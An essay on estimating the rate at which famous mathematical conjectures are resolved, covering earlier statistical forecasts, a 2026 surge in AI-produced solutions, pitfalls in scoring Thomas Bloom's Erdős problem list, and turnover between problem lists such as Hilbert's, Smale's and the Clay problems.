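Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland published the earliest forecast in *New Scientist* in December 2010. They used the time it had taken to solve 18 problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) describes the argument that followed. One reader objected that the forecast was based only on solved problems. Another critic said that the method assumed a stable process, although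 there were now far more mathematicians, with better tools.

Hisano and Sornette therefore collected a larger sample that included open problems. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and left out 16 whose dates they could not establish. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had solved 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open.

They then simulated catalogues in which the number of new conjectures grew by 2% a year, as in the real data, and each conjecture received a random waiting time. When they assumed that waiting times were exponentially distributed, a constant rate of 0.01 a year came closest to the real catalogue. This rate means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. Three other kinds of distribution fitted about as well, but they preferred the exponential because it was the simplest. About half a dozen solved conjectures did not fit the exponential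 distribution. They concluded that they could not really reject a constant rate of 0.01, which is much weaker than showing that the rate is constant.

Using this rate, Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%, which is what a rate of 0.01 gives over the 53 years from 1971. But in 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years. At a constant rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was about 11%. They say they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but they don't show the calculation. That adjustment would have had to more than quadruple their fitted rate to raise the chance from 11% to 41%.

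Nobody solved the problem by 2024. One failure is only weak evidence against a forecast of 41% or 50%, so we can learn little about the methods from it. The more useful lesson is to distinguish the chance of a solution at the start from the chance that remains, because the two are easy to confuse for any problem that has been open for a long time.

The third estimate comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Bergal explains in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the project collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. It computed a Kaplan–Meier curve and fitted an exponential to it, which gave a half-life of 117 years, or a rate of about 0.6% a year. The fit left out the last point, at 750 years, where the curve reaches zero. A Kaplan–Meier curve drops to zero whenever the problem with the longest wait in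 the data is solved, so that point depends on a single conjecture.

Both of the later estimates rely on Wikipedia, so they are not independent, yet one half-life is 70% longer than the other. It seems fair to conclude that the half-life of a famous conjecture was roughly a century, and to disregard the second digit of either figure.

AI Impacts made its estimate because the time it takes to solve problems in mathematics could, Bergal suggests, be a starting point for guessing how long theoretical problems in AI will take, to the extent that the two kinds of problem are alike.

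### Which conjectures people remember

No statistical method can correct for conjectures that are missing from the data. Wikipedia's list records the conjectures people remember today, and they may remember a conjecture because of what became of it.

Conjectures that are solved quickly are the most likely to be missing from a catalogue. If a mathematician poses a question and a colleague answers it three years later, the answer becomes a theorem and few people will remember that it was ever a conjecture. Hisano and Sornette found signs of this gap in their own catalogue, which had fewer conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve than the growth in the number of conjectures would suggest. Leaving out such problems makes mathematicians seem to solve problems more slowly than they do.

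Fame can also make mathematics look faster at solving problems than it is. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. A question from 1750 that everybody gave up on has probably been forgotten, so the estimate leaves it out. But some conjectures are famous because they are so hard, which makes mathematics look slower, and nobody knows the net effect.

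The growing number of mathematicians also causes two problems. The simpler one is that most conjectures are young. If the number of new conjectures grows by 2% a year, half of all the conjectures ever posed are less than 35 years old, and a young conjecture can only have been open for a short time. The Kaplan–Meier estimator corrects for this by counting each conjecture only for as long as people have been able to observe it.

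Measuring how fast problems are solved does not correct for the number of people working on them, and more people should solve the same questions sooner. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of conjectures had grown at about the same pace as the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If that stand-in is accurate, the number of mathematicians per conjecture has stayed about the same, which may be why a constant rate of solution fits at all. But they thought the number of mathematicians had probably grown faster than the population, in which case a constant rate would mean that each solution now takes more work than it used to.

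### A check on Hilbert's list

Hilbert's list avoids some of these biases, because he chose the problems in 1900 without knowing which ones people would solve. A problem stays on the list even if someone solved it quickly, as Dehn did with the 3rd, or everyone gave up on it.

At a rate of 0.01 a year, mathematicians should have solved about 72% of the list after 126 years. With a half-life of 117 years, they should have solved about 53%. Excluding the two vague entries, they have actually solved 43% under strict scoring and 71% under lenient scoring.

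The higher rate matches the lenient score almost exactly, and the lower rate falls between the two scores. With only 21 problems, chance alone could easily shift a score by ten percentage points in either direction. The strict score is therefore compatible with the lower rate but hard to reconcile with the higher one, while the lenient score is roughly compatible with both. The scorer's decision about six contested problems affects the comparison more than the choice between the two studies.

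We can also estimate a rate from the list itself, using the date each problem was solved, or the later date where there is more than one. Under strict scoring, the 21 entries were open for a total of 1,969 years, and mathematicians solved nine of them. That is a rate of 0.46% a year, or a half-life of about 152 years. Under lenient scoring, they solved 15 in 1,667 years, which is a rate of 0.9% a year, or a half-life of about 77 years.

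We can also use the dates to test roughly whether the rate was constant. Under lenient scoring, mathematicians resolved 10 of the 21 problems in the first 63 years. At the same rate, they would have resolved about five of the remaining 11 in the next 63 years, and they did resolve five. Under strict scoring, they resolved six in the first 63 years and three in the next 63, compared with the four or so expected at a constant rate. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they show no clear slowdown or speed-up over the period.

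### What happened to the rate in 2026

If open problems are solved at a rate of 0.01 a year each, about half a problem out of 100 should be solved in six months. djbinder counted 32 solutions in his analysis of 2 December 2026.

djbinder needed a way to decide which problems matter, because it is easy to inflate a count with obscure ones. In October 2025, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten Erdős problems that turned out to be in the literature already. He ranked problems by how often papers mention them in their titles and abstracts, using zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical publications. He did this for every year since 1975, so the result is closer to a series of dated lists than to one list drawn up with hindsight. An unimportant problem can still rank high if it is fashionable, but the ranking does not depend on anybody's opinion of the solution.

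The 32 solutions are more than mathematicians found for the top 100 problems from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and again in 2008. The jump appears at every level of the ranking:

| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Rate per year | Solved since May 2026 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
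| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

The historical column covers 177 solutions, about three times as many as Hisano and Sornette had, and comes from a different source, yet it gives nearly the same rate of 1% a year. This makes it more likely that their figure was about right for well-known problems, despite their doubts about the data.

At the 2026 rate of 95% a year, mathematicians and their AI systems would solve about 61% of a fixed list in one year. The share is lower than 95% because a fixed list shrinks as its problems are solved, whereas the ranking fills up again as other problems move into the places of solved ones. The top ten is so small that one solution more or less would change its rate by 19 percentage points.

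AI systems solve much the same mix of problems as people did, only far more of them, judging by the share of results that are counterexamples or other disproofs. djbinder found that explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the results that people found over the previous decade. Disproofs in general, which include arguments that a statement must be false without showing a case where it fails, account for about a third of both groups. The mix matters because there was speculation earlier in 2026 that language models are especially good at finding counterexamples. A surge made up of counterexamples would be weaker evidence about mathematics as a whole, since a long search can sometimes turn one up without much new understanding.

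No one could have predicted this from the old rate. At the start of 2026, that rate implied a 1% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within the year. The critics of the forecast in New Scientist had warned that the past is a poor guide if the process changes, and in 2026 it changed more than any of them had suggested.

### Counting the attempts as well

Most news about AI in mathematics concerns successes. To judge how good a system is, we also need to know how many problems it tried. OpenAI provided this number on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 papers by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and had sorted the results into 372 groups.

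In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) treat the groups as 372 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Counterexamples made up 21%, close to the share that djbinder later found. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%. Within four days of the release, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

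About 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%, were fully solved. Including problems solved only in a special case raises the total to 372, or about 9%. Mathematicians used to take about six years to solve 6% of the best-known open problems, although the 4,000 problems may well have been easier on average.

Some were certainly prominent. The results included 90 problems from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking that AI models produce by comparing problems in pairs and that is explicitly not a consensus of experts. Its October edition lists 243 of the 500 as open with some special cases solved. A simple count of solved problems would miss this progress on nearly half the list.

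According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service. This average covers only successes, like the average waiting time of solved conjectures, so it is not an estimate of how long an open problem now takes. Such an estimate would have to include the time the model spent on the roughly 3,600 problems for which it found nothing worth publishing.

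Leech and colleagues also note that OpenAI had earlier reported a success rate of 45%. The company's models probably had not become so much worse. OpenAI may have chosen different problems, and three hours per result rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that it had used before. Either change could lower the success rate even if the model were just as capable.

### What a resolution rate measures

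A resolution rate is roughly the number of serious attempts each open problem receives in a year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The number of attempts depends on how much effort people put in, and the chance of success depends on how difficult the problems are and how powerful the tools are. Separating the effects of effort, difficulty and tools requires other information about the field.

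The rate can fall just because the remaining problems are harder. Suppose a list starts with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and each year researchers solve 2% of the remaining easy ones and 0.2% of the remaining hard ones. At first, they solve 1.1% of the list per year. A century later, most of the easy problems are gone, and they solve less than 0.5% of what is left each year. They still solve each kind of problem at the same rate, but someone who looked only at the overall rate would think the field was in decline.

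The same effect makes it risky to project the 2026 rates forward. If P versus NP were a typical top-ten problem, the new rate would give it a 61% chance of being solved within a year. That figure is no more reliable than the 50% figure from 2010, because the problems still open are increasingly those that the new systems have already failed to solve. Whether enough new problems will replace the solved ones is a separate question.

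Effort varies widely between problems. djbinder estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the computing for a typical AI solution cost about $110, based on nine problems for which he had data. He treats the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, as an outlier because the computing for its solution cost about $2.7 million. He also suggests that AI systems may have done so well on the top ten partly because people directed more effort at the most famous problems. A company can, to some extent, raise its resolution rate by spending more.

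People usually want to know how powerful the tools are, and 2026 shows this unusually clearly. The famous open problems in May were the same ones that had been open the year before, and the number of mathematicians cannot have grown much by November, so difficulty and human effort explain almost none of the fiftyfold increase. The remaining causes are better AI systems and companies' spending on the computing to run them. These two are harder to separate, because nobody would have spent the money on systems that could not solve the problems.

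Comparing two fields is much harder than comparing the same field before and after such a short period. If one field solves 1% of its listed problems per year and another solves 3%, the faster one may have better methods, three times as many researchers per problem, or a list of easier problems.

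## Telling new solutions from old ones in the list of Erdős problems

A resolution rate is only as accurate as the records of which problems were open and when they were solved. These records are fairly easy to compile for Hilbert's 23 problems, because historians have studied each one, but much harder for the thousands of problems Erdős posed, most of which few people know. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,200 of Erdős's problems and labels each as open or solved. A change to "solved" means that Bloom has learned of a solution, which may be new or decades old.

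### How Bloom built the list

Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered his questions across them and his letters. An older website, *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, covers only his questions about graphs, which are networks of points and links. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom began a broader list for his own use in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. It started with a couple of hundred entries.

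Bloom explains on the site that he plans to include only the interesting problems Erdős posed, which he admits is a personal judgement. A problem qualifies if Erdős put it on a published list of problems or offered money for a solution. Bloom usually leaves out questions that make sense only inside a technical paper, such as whether someone can improve a particular lemma. He also includes some problems by other people that Erdős liked to repeat.

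Bloom has reworded many of the problems because he often found Erdős's statements hard to follow. Where a statement was ambiguous, he chose the version he thought most sensible. This has to be done before anyone can score the list, but it means that a solver may be answering Bloom's question rather than Erdős's. The wording can also change later. Terence Tao (2025), who helps to maintain the data behind the site, noted that the site records when a problem's status last changed but not when its wording did. Anyone who wants to use the site as a dated list therefore has to save a copy.

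A problem's status changes when a reader reports a solution, by email or in a comment under the problem, and Bloom accepts it. He warns that the labels are not fully up to date, so a problem labelled "unsolved" may already have been solved.

The site also uses more than two labels, and Huschenbeth (2026) explains that it counts problems as open if they have the label "open", "verifiable" or "falsifiable". The last two are for problems that one finite example would prove or refute. Problem 580 has the label "decidable", which means that only a finite calculation remains, yet the site shows it as open. Huschenbeth suggests that the calculation may be far too long to carry out.

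### What the counts leave out

The number of open problems on the site has fallen slowly:

| Date | Open | Solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 685 | 420 | 1,105 |
| Early August 2026 | 652 | 565 | 1,217 |
| 17 October 2026 | 645 | 576 | 1,221 |

The first row comes from Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke's chapter in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the second from Quanta Magazine, and the third from Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which used a saved copy of the database.

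In just under a year, the number of open problems fell by 40, while the number of solved ones rose by 156. The figures differ because Bloom and his readers added 116 problems in the meantime. Neither figure measures how many problems mathematicians solved that year, since some of the added problems may already have had solutions.

Counting changes of status is a better measure. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. If these and the 685 problems still open in October 2025 had all been on the site throughout, 14% of the open problems would have changed status in 20 months, or about 8% a year. The list was shorter at the start, so the true rate is probably higher.

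That is at least eight times the historical rate for well-known conjectures, and it predates any AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own. Mathematicians are unlikely to have suddenly become eight times as good at solving problems. Some of the 111 problems had been solved years earlier, and Bloom's site only drew attention to the old proofs. Many of the others were probably problems that hardly anyone had tried until they appeared on the site.

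The database can also make a fast period look slow. Between early August and 17 October 2026, the number of solved problems rose by 11, slightly slower than the pace of 2024 and 2025, although AI systems were solving famous problems elsewhere in mathematics at many times the old rate. The remaining Erdős problems may be unusually hard, or the labels may lag behind the results. The dates are too coarse to tell which, because Willems dates changes by comparing saved copies of the database, and two successive copies are 38 days apart.

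### Problem 333

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted on Bloom's site a proof that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely by itself.

Problem 333 is about sets of whole numbers. Suppose the share of numbers up to N that belong to a set A shrinks towards zero as N grows. The question is whether there is always a set B, with far fewer than √N members up to N, such that every member of A is the sum of two members of B, and the answer is no.

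A few hours later another user pointed out that the answer follows from a theorem about finite sets that Erdős himself had proved with Newman in *Bases for Sets of Integers* (1977). The paper mentions only briefly that results for infinite sets generally follow too, by "the familiar process of condensation". That may be why people missed the connection, apparently including Erdős, who posed the problem in print in 1980.

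Barreto had now made this mistake twice, and he asked the site's other users to search the literature more carefully. A stricter check of the proof would not have prevented the mistake, because Lean can certify that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

In this case the answer came three years before the question, so the problem was never open and should not enter a resolution rate. Counting from 1980 to the correction on Bloom's site would also give a false waiting time of 45 years.

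Barreto and Price had more success on 4 January 2026 with Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the site's statement of the problem was too vague to tell whether their first solution answered the question Erdős had intended. After some clarification, GPT-5.2 Pro gave a further argument, and Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, produced a formal version on 6 January. Nobody had found an earlier solution at the time of writing. That is about the strongest evidence of novelty a search can provide, since any search could miss an earlier solution.

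### From 700 problems to four new solutions

The user who corrected Barreto belonged to a team led by Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory. The team already knew about the 1977 paper because its AI system, Aletheia, had found the solution there. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running Aletheia on 700 problems labelled "open". Aletheia checked its own answers first, and mathematicians then examined the ones that passed.

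| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Tried by Aletheia | 700 |
| Answer passed the AI check | 212 |
| Answer technically correct | 63 |
| Answer addressed the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 4 |

The step from 63 to 13 removed more correct answers than any other, because 50 valid arguments addressed a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. Sometimes Erdős himself had misstated the problem. Problem 75 asks whether an infinite graph with certain properties exists. Bloom copied it accurately from a 1995 paper, but Erdős had left out a condition there that he included in two other papers. Aletheia solved the version on the site, and the team learned only from outside experts that it was the wrong one.

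In nine of the remaining 13 cases, the literature already contained an answer. Aletheia found the published solution to five of these. It worked out answers to the other four, and people later found earlier solutions. Problem 397, for example, had appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and someone on a web forum had called it too easy. Two mathematicians had solved Problem 1089 in a remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it.

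Feng and colleagues worry about "subconscious plagiarism" in such cases, because Aletheia may have learned the earlier solution in training and reproduced it without citing it. This matters a great deal for judging what the system can do, but less for judging mathematics as a field, because the problem was already solved.

The paper's abstract lists five new solutions and eight old ones, but its classification of the individual problems gives four new and nine old. The team had already moved the solution to Problem 935 from new to old. Within a week of the paper's appearance, Wouter van Doorn, an active member of Bloom's site, had noticed that this solution used the same construction as a comment he had posted under a different problem in November 2025.

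Of the four new solutions, only those to Problems 652 and 1051 are complete. Problems 654 and 1040 each contain more than one question, and Aletheia correctly answered only one question in each. Under strict scoring, the screening of 700 problems therefore produced two new solutions.

Nobody knows how many of the 700 problems were really open, so neither 13 out of 700 nor 2 out of 700 is a reliable rate at which an AI system solves open problems. In 2025, Sawhney and Sellke had used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten other problems on the site. Together, the two searches found earlier answers, some of them partial, to 19 problems that people had thought open. There are probably more, since neither search was exhaustive. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult.

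### Nine formal statements

A second Google DeepMind team tried to avoid vague wording by using only the 353 problems that volunteers had already translated into Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model writes a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again, up to 3,000 times. The system solved nine of the 353, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

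When it failed, it often relied on a single unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words. In other failed attempts, it cited theorems that did not exist. An ordinary reader might have missed either fault, but Lean does not accept a proof with an unproved step.

Formal statements remove vagueness only if they match what the author meant. Several of these problems involve density, which is the share of the numbers up to N that belong to a set, as N grows. If the share never settles, one can use the highest or lowest level it keeps returning to, called the upper and lower density. One part of Problem 741 is whether a set A, for which the sums of two members have positive density, can always be split into two parts that each have the same property. The system proved that the answer is no for ordinary density and yes for upper density, while the question is still open for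 lower density.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, because some problems have several parts. They regard four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Bloom's site also marks Problem 741 as solved, despite the trouble over density. The other two remain open, since the system answered only two of the three parts of one problem and only a variant of the other.

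### Obscure problems and the unit distance problem

Bloom has criticised people who use the number of solved Erdős problems to measure progress in AI. The problems vary hugely in difficulty and importance, and Adamczewski and Bloom say many of the ones AI has solved were obscure and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website revived them. The solutions were often simple modifications of known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom make an exception for problems 90, 146 and 183, which are famous and were the subject of many earlier papers.

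Number 90 is the unit distance problem, which is to find the most pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a suitable grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid, so that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians believed him, but in May 2026 OpenAI's model settled the problem by finding arrangements with more pairs than he had thought possible.

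The model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Nine mathematicians published a companion paper with a simpler version of the argument. Tim Gowers wrote in that paper that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, without hesitation. Others improved on the result within weeks.

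The method was also useful elsewhere. Erdős conjectured that adding and multiplying every pair of numbers in a finite set must give very many different sums or very many different products. Using related techniques, four mathematicians, including Bloom, found sets of real numbers for which both counts are smaller than the conjecture allows. The original question, about whole numbers, is still open.

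Yet a simple count gives the unit distance problem no more weight than Problem 397, the olympiad question.

### Ways to weight the problems

Erdős often offered prizes, from $10 to several thousand dollars, which could be used to weight the problems. Bloom thinks the amount is often a reasonable measure of how interesting or difficult Erdős found a problem, though Erdős sometimes offered different sums for the same one. The largest prizes would dominate any total. Erdős offered $5,000 for a proof that a set of whole numbers must contain arbitrarily long evenly spaced sequences if the sum of its members' reciprocals is infinite. That problem would count as much as 200 problems worth $25 each, and the many problems without a prize would have no weight. The amounts also reflect one man's opinion at the time, and the value of the dollar changed over his career.

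Citations draw on the judgement of many more people, as in djbinder's ranking of conjectures by how often papers mention them. But papers about a problem are easier to find if it has a well-known name, and many Erdős problems had none before Bloom numbered them. Citations also favour subjects with many researchers. A solution brings a burst of new papers, so a fair weighting has to count only papers from before the solution appeared.

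Bloom has tried a third approach, using his own expert judgment. In August 2026 he picked 65 of the 652 open problems on his site as the most interesting and apparently difficult. He included only problems whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. His selection leaves out some problems with large prizes and includes many with none.

Bloom calls the choice "very personal and subjective", and it leans towards his interests. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which all sums of two members are different. A single new idea about these sets might solve several of them at once, although Bloom would find that surprising.

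Adamczewski, who works at the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom then tested five AI models on the selection. They split two of the problems into several statements, which made 68 tasks, and allowed $300 for each. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Astra solved five when given repeated attempts and larger budgets, which brought the total cost to over $220,000.

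One of the five was Problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this.

An expert's choice of problems is most useful when it is made before the results, because it is tempting to call a problem minor once a machine has solved it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), for instance, describes Problem 728 as open but minor, and says that it was solved with known methods. That may well be right, but nobody can tell how the problem would have been rated if it had stayed open for another ten years. Bloom's selection avoids this difficulty for solutions found after August 2026. It doesn't help with earlier ones, because he chose only from problems that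 were still open, which excluded the unit distance problem.

### Checks for any problem list

Before scoring a list, one should search the literature for every entry, including those everyone believes are open. Searching for the problem's name is not enough, since the answer may be in a theorem about finite sets, a remark in a paper on another subject or an old examination question. AI systems are now good at such searches, but they also invent references, so someone still has to read what they find. It is safer to write "no earlier solution found by this date" than "new".

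The date to record is when the solution first became public. The date of a status change is only the latest possible date of the solution, so the true waiting time may be much shorter. A scorer who cannot find the earlier date can leave the problem out of the rate and report how many were left out.

The scorer should give central problems a separate score, in addition to the score for the whole list. The scorer should choose these problems without looking at what became of them, using prizes, citations from before the solution or an expert's earlier selection. If these methods give different answers for a problem, it helps to report the score with and without it. The separate score matters much more for a list like Bloom's, where most of the changes in status can come from problems few people had tried to solve, than for a short list like Hilbert's, where every problem was prominent.

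## Checking whether solved problems are replaced by new ones

A resolution rate tests only the first part of the claim that a healthy field answers its central questions and replaces them with new ones. Testing the second part requires two lists of open problems from the same field, made some years apart.

### How to compare two lists

The comparison begins by looking for the closest relative of each later entry on the earlier list. An entry is carried over if both lists ask the same question, a successor question if it arises from the answer to an older one, and new if neither is true. The simplest measure of change is then

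turnover share = (successor questions + new entries) / all entries on the later list

If a later list has ten entries, of which four are carried over, one is a successor and five are new, the turnover share is 60%.

A high share can arise because researchers solve the field's problems or because they lose interest in them. To tell which, one has to look up what happened to every entry that disappeared. Some may be missing only because the compiler of the later list had different interests. It also helps to record when someone first posed each new entry, because a question may be older than its first appearance on a list.

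### From Hilbert to Smale

In 1998 the American mathematician Steve Smale published a list of 18 problems for the next century. Vladimir Arnold had asked several mathematicians for such lists, with Hilbert's example in mind. Smale chose problems that were simple to state, that he knew at first hand, and whose solution he thought would matter greatly to mathematics. The table compares his list with Hilbert's and gives each problem's status as of 5 December 2026.

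| No. | Question in brief | Compared with 1900 | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Riemann hypothesis | Carried over (8th) | Solved, 2026 |
| 2 | The Poincaré conjecture: is a closed three-dimensional space a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point? | New | Solved, 2003 |
| 3 | P versus NP | New | Open |
| 4 | Do polynomials that take few steps to compute have few whole-number roots? | New | Open |
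| 5 | Can one decide within a reasonable time limit whether an equation in two unknowns has a whole-number solution? | Successor (10th) | Open |
| 6 | Can bodies under gravity keep a fixed formation in only finitely many ways? | New | Open |
| 7 | Find a fast way to spread points evenly over a sphere | New | Open |
| 8 | Add changing prices to the theory of market equilibrium | New | Contested |
| 9 | Is there a method for linear programming whose number of steps does not depend on the size of the numbers? | New | Solved, 2026 |
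| 10 | Can a tiny smooth change make a nearly repeating orbit repeat exactly? | New | Open |
| 11 | Do most one-dimensional systems settle into simple behaviour? | New | Split: yes for real numbers (2007), open for complex ones |
| 12 | Do most smooth transformations commute only with their own repetitions? | New | Open |
| 13 | How many isolated repeating orbits can a polynomial system in the plane have? | Carried over (16th) | Open |
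| 14 | Are Lorenz's weather equations truly chaotic? | New | Solved, 2002 |
| 15 | Do the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids always have smooth solutions? | New | Solved, 2026 |
| 16 | The Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse | New | Contested |
| 17 | Can one solve systems of polynomial equations quickly on average? | New | Solved, 2008–2016 |
| 18 | What are the limits of intelligence, human and artificial? | New | Too vague |

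Two of the 18 entries are carried over, so the turnover share is 16/18, or 89%. Only one of the 16 new entries is clearly a successor question. Matiyasevich's answer to Hilbert's 10th problem ruled out a procedure that works for equations with any number of unknowns, but one for equations with two unknowns was still possible. Smale asked whether such a procedure exists and how long it would take.

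The century looks less successful when the missing problems are examined. Of the 21 Hilbert problems that Smale did not carry over, only eight had accepted answers when his list appeared. Hales added a ninth later that year with his proof about packing spheres. Mathematicians had not abandoned the rest. For instance, a good part of number theory in 1998 concerned Hilbert's 9th and 12th problems, which Smale left out because he worked on other things.

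Smale's own list now has a strict score of 6 out of 18 (33%), double the score at the end of 2025, and a lenient score of 44%. The 16th entry, the Jacobian conjecture, counts as contested because the counterexample of July 2026 disproves it in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case, which specialists had long treated as a separate and more plausible claim, is still open.

### The Clay problems, two years later

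In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems. Four were also on Smale's list: the Riemann hypothesis, the Poincaré conjecture, P versus NP and the Navier–Stokes problem. The other three were not:

- The Hodge conjecture concerns which features of a space defined by polynomial equations come from smaller spaces of the same kind inside it.
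- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture connects the number of fractional solutions of certain cubic equations with the behaviour of a function related to zeta.
- The Yang–Mills problem asks for a rigorous version of the theory behind the nuclear forces, and for a proof that its lightest particle has some mass.

The turnover share is therefore 3/7, or 43%, after only two years. Mathematics had hardly changed in that time, and all three additions were decades old, so the difference comes from who chose the problems. Lists by different people should show a good deal of turnover even if nothing has happened in the field, so 89% over a century is less impressive than it looks.

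Mathematicians have solved three of the seven Clay problems: the Poincaré conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. The first two had the same wording for everyone, but the Navier–Stokes problem was worded differently on Clay's list and Smale's. The question, according to Quanta Magazine, is whether a tiny part of a fluid can start to flow infinitely fast. Clay's rules accept an example in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI's system found one in September 2026. Smale had asked about a fluid with no such force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster settled that version in November, also with heavy use of AI, so for about two months the problem was solved on Clay's list and open on Smale's.

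The Riemann hypothesis is the only problem on all three lists. Number theory still advanced while the hypothesis remained open, as mathematicians extended the question to many functions besides zeta. The extended versions that are still unsolved are obvious candidates for the next list.

### Thurston's 24 questions

William Thurston, an American topologist, ended a 1982 survey article with 24 questions, most about three-dimensional spaces and their symmetries. When Jean-Pierre Otal went through them in 2014, mathematicians had answered all but one or two, depending on how you score a loosely worded question about spaces that come from number theory. At a rate of 1% a year, they would have answered six or seven.

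Thurston's questions were probably no easier than Smale's. For example, Thurston conjectured that one can cut every closed three-dimensional space into pieces, each with one of eight standard geometries. Grigori Perelman's proof of this in 2003 also settled the Poincaré conjecture, which is a special case. But Thurston's questions were closely related, so one advance could answer several. Ian Agol's work of 2012, which built on ideas of Daniel Wise, settled four. Thurston had also chosen questions that fit a research plan he could already partly see. A high score on such a list shows that the plan was good and that able people followed it, which is a different achievement from solving unrelated problems that others had failed to solve.

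Nobody has published a second list of the same kind, so the turnover share can't be computed. But solved problems have led to new questions. Topologists learned a lot from Agol's results about the finite groups that can be derived from the loops in a three-dimensional space. They then asked whether these groups are enough to identify the space, and in 2020 Martin Bridson and colleagues proved that in some cases they are.

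### Ginzburg's list in physics

The Russian physicist Vitaly Ginzburg first published a list of especially important problems in physics and astrophysics in 1971. He kept revising it, and the version in his 2003 Nobel lecture has 30 entries. Ginzburg compiled both versions, so differences in taste between compilers cannot explain the turnover in the problems listed.

By a rough match, between a quarter and a third of the 2003 entries had no counterpart in 1971. These include string theory, dark matter, gamma-ray bursts, and fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules). Ginzburg had removed very few of the 1971 entries. One was about a metallic liquid that forms in very cold semiconductors when light knocks electrons loose and they condense into droplets along with the gaps they leave behind. He probably removed it because physicists had worked out its main properties in the 1970s.

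The list changed so slowly partly because its entries are broad topics. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but in 1971 the best one known worked only up to about 21 degrees above absolute zero. Ginzburg wanted to know whether one could work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, 77 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987, following a discovery by Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller the year before, physicists found one that works at 93 degrees. High-temperature superconductivity was still on the list in 2003, but with room temperature as an added goal, and by then physicists were also trying to explain why the new materials work. Someone who compared only the headings would count one problem still open after 32 years and miss that Ginzburg's original question had been answered and followed by two new ones.

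Some of the problems on Ginzburg's 2003 list now have clear answers. He listed the detection of gravitational waves, and detectors in the United States recorded the first in September 2015. Two years later, astronomers traced a short gamma-ray burst to a collision of two neutron stars. Metallic hydrogen, on the list from the start, is contested. Two Harvard physicists reported in 2017 that they had made it, but others did not accept their evidence. Nobody knows yet what dark matter is.

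Many of Ginzburg's additions came more from new observations than from answers to older questions. Physics can therefore have a high turnover share but few successor questions in the strict sense, and it would be odd to count that against the field.

### From Hilbert's 9th and 12th problems to the Langlands programme

Mathematics gets fewer surprises from instruments, so it depends more on questions that arise from earlier answers. Hilbert's 9th and 12th problems, which are on neither the Smale nor the Clay list, began one of the longest chains of such questions.

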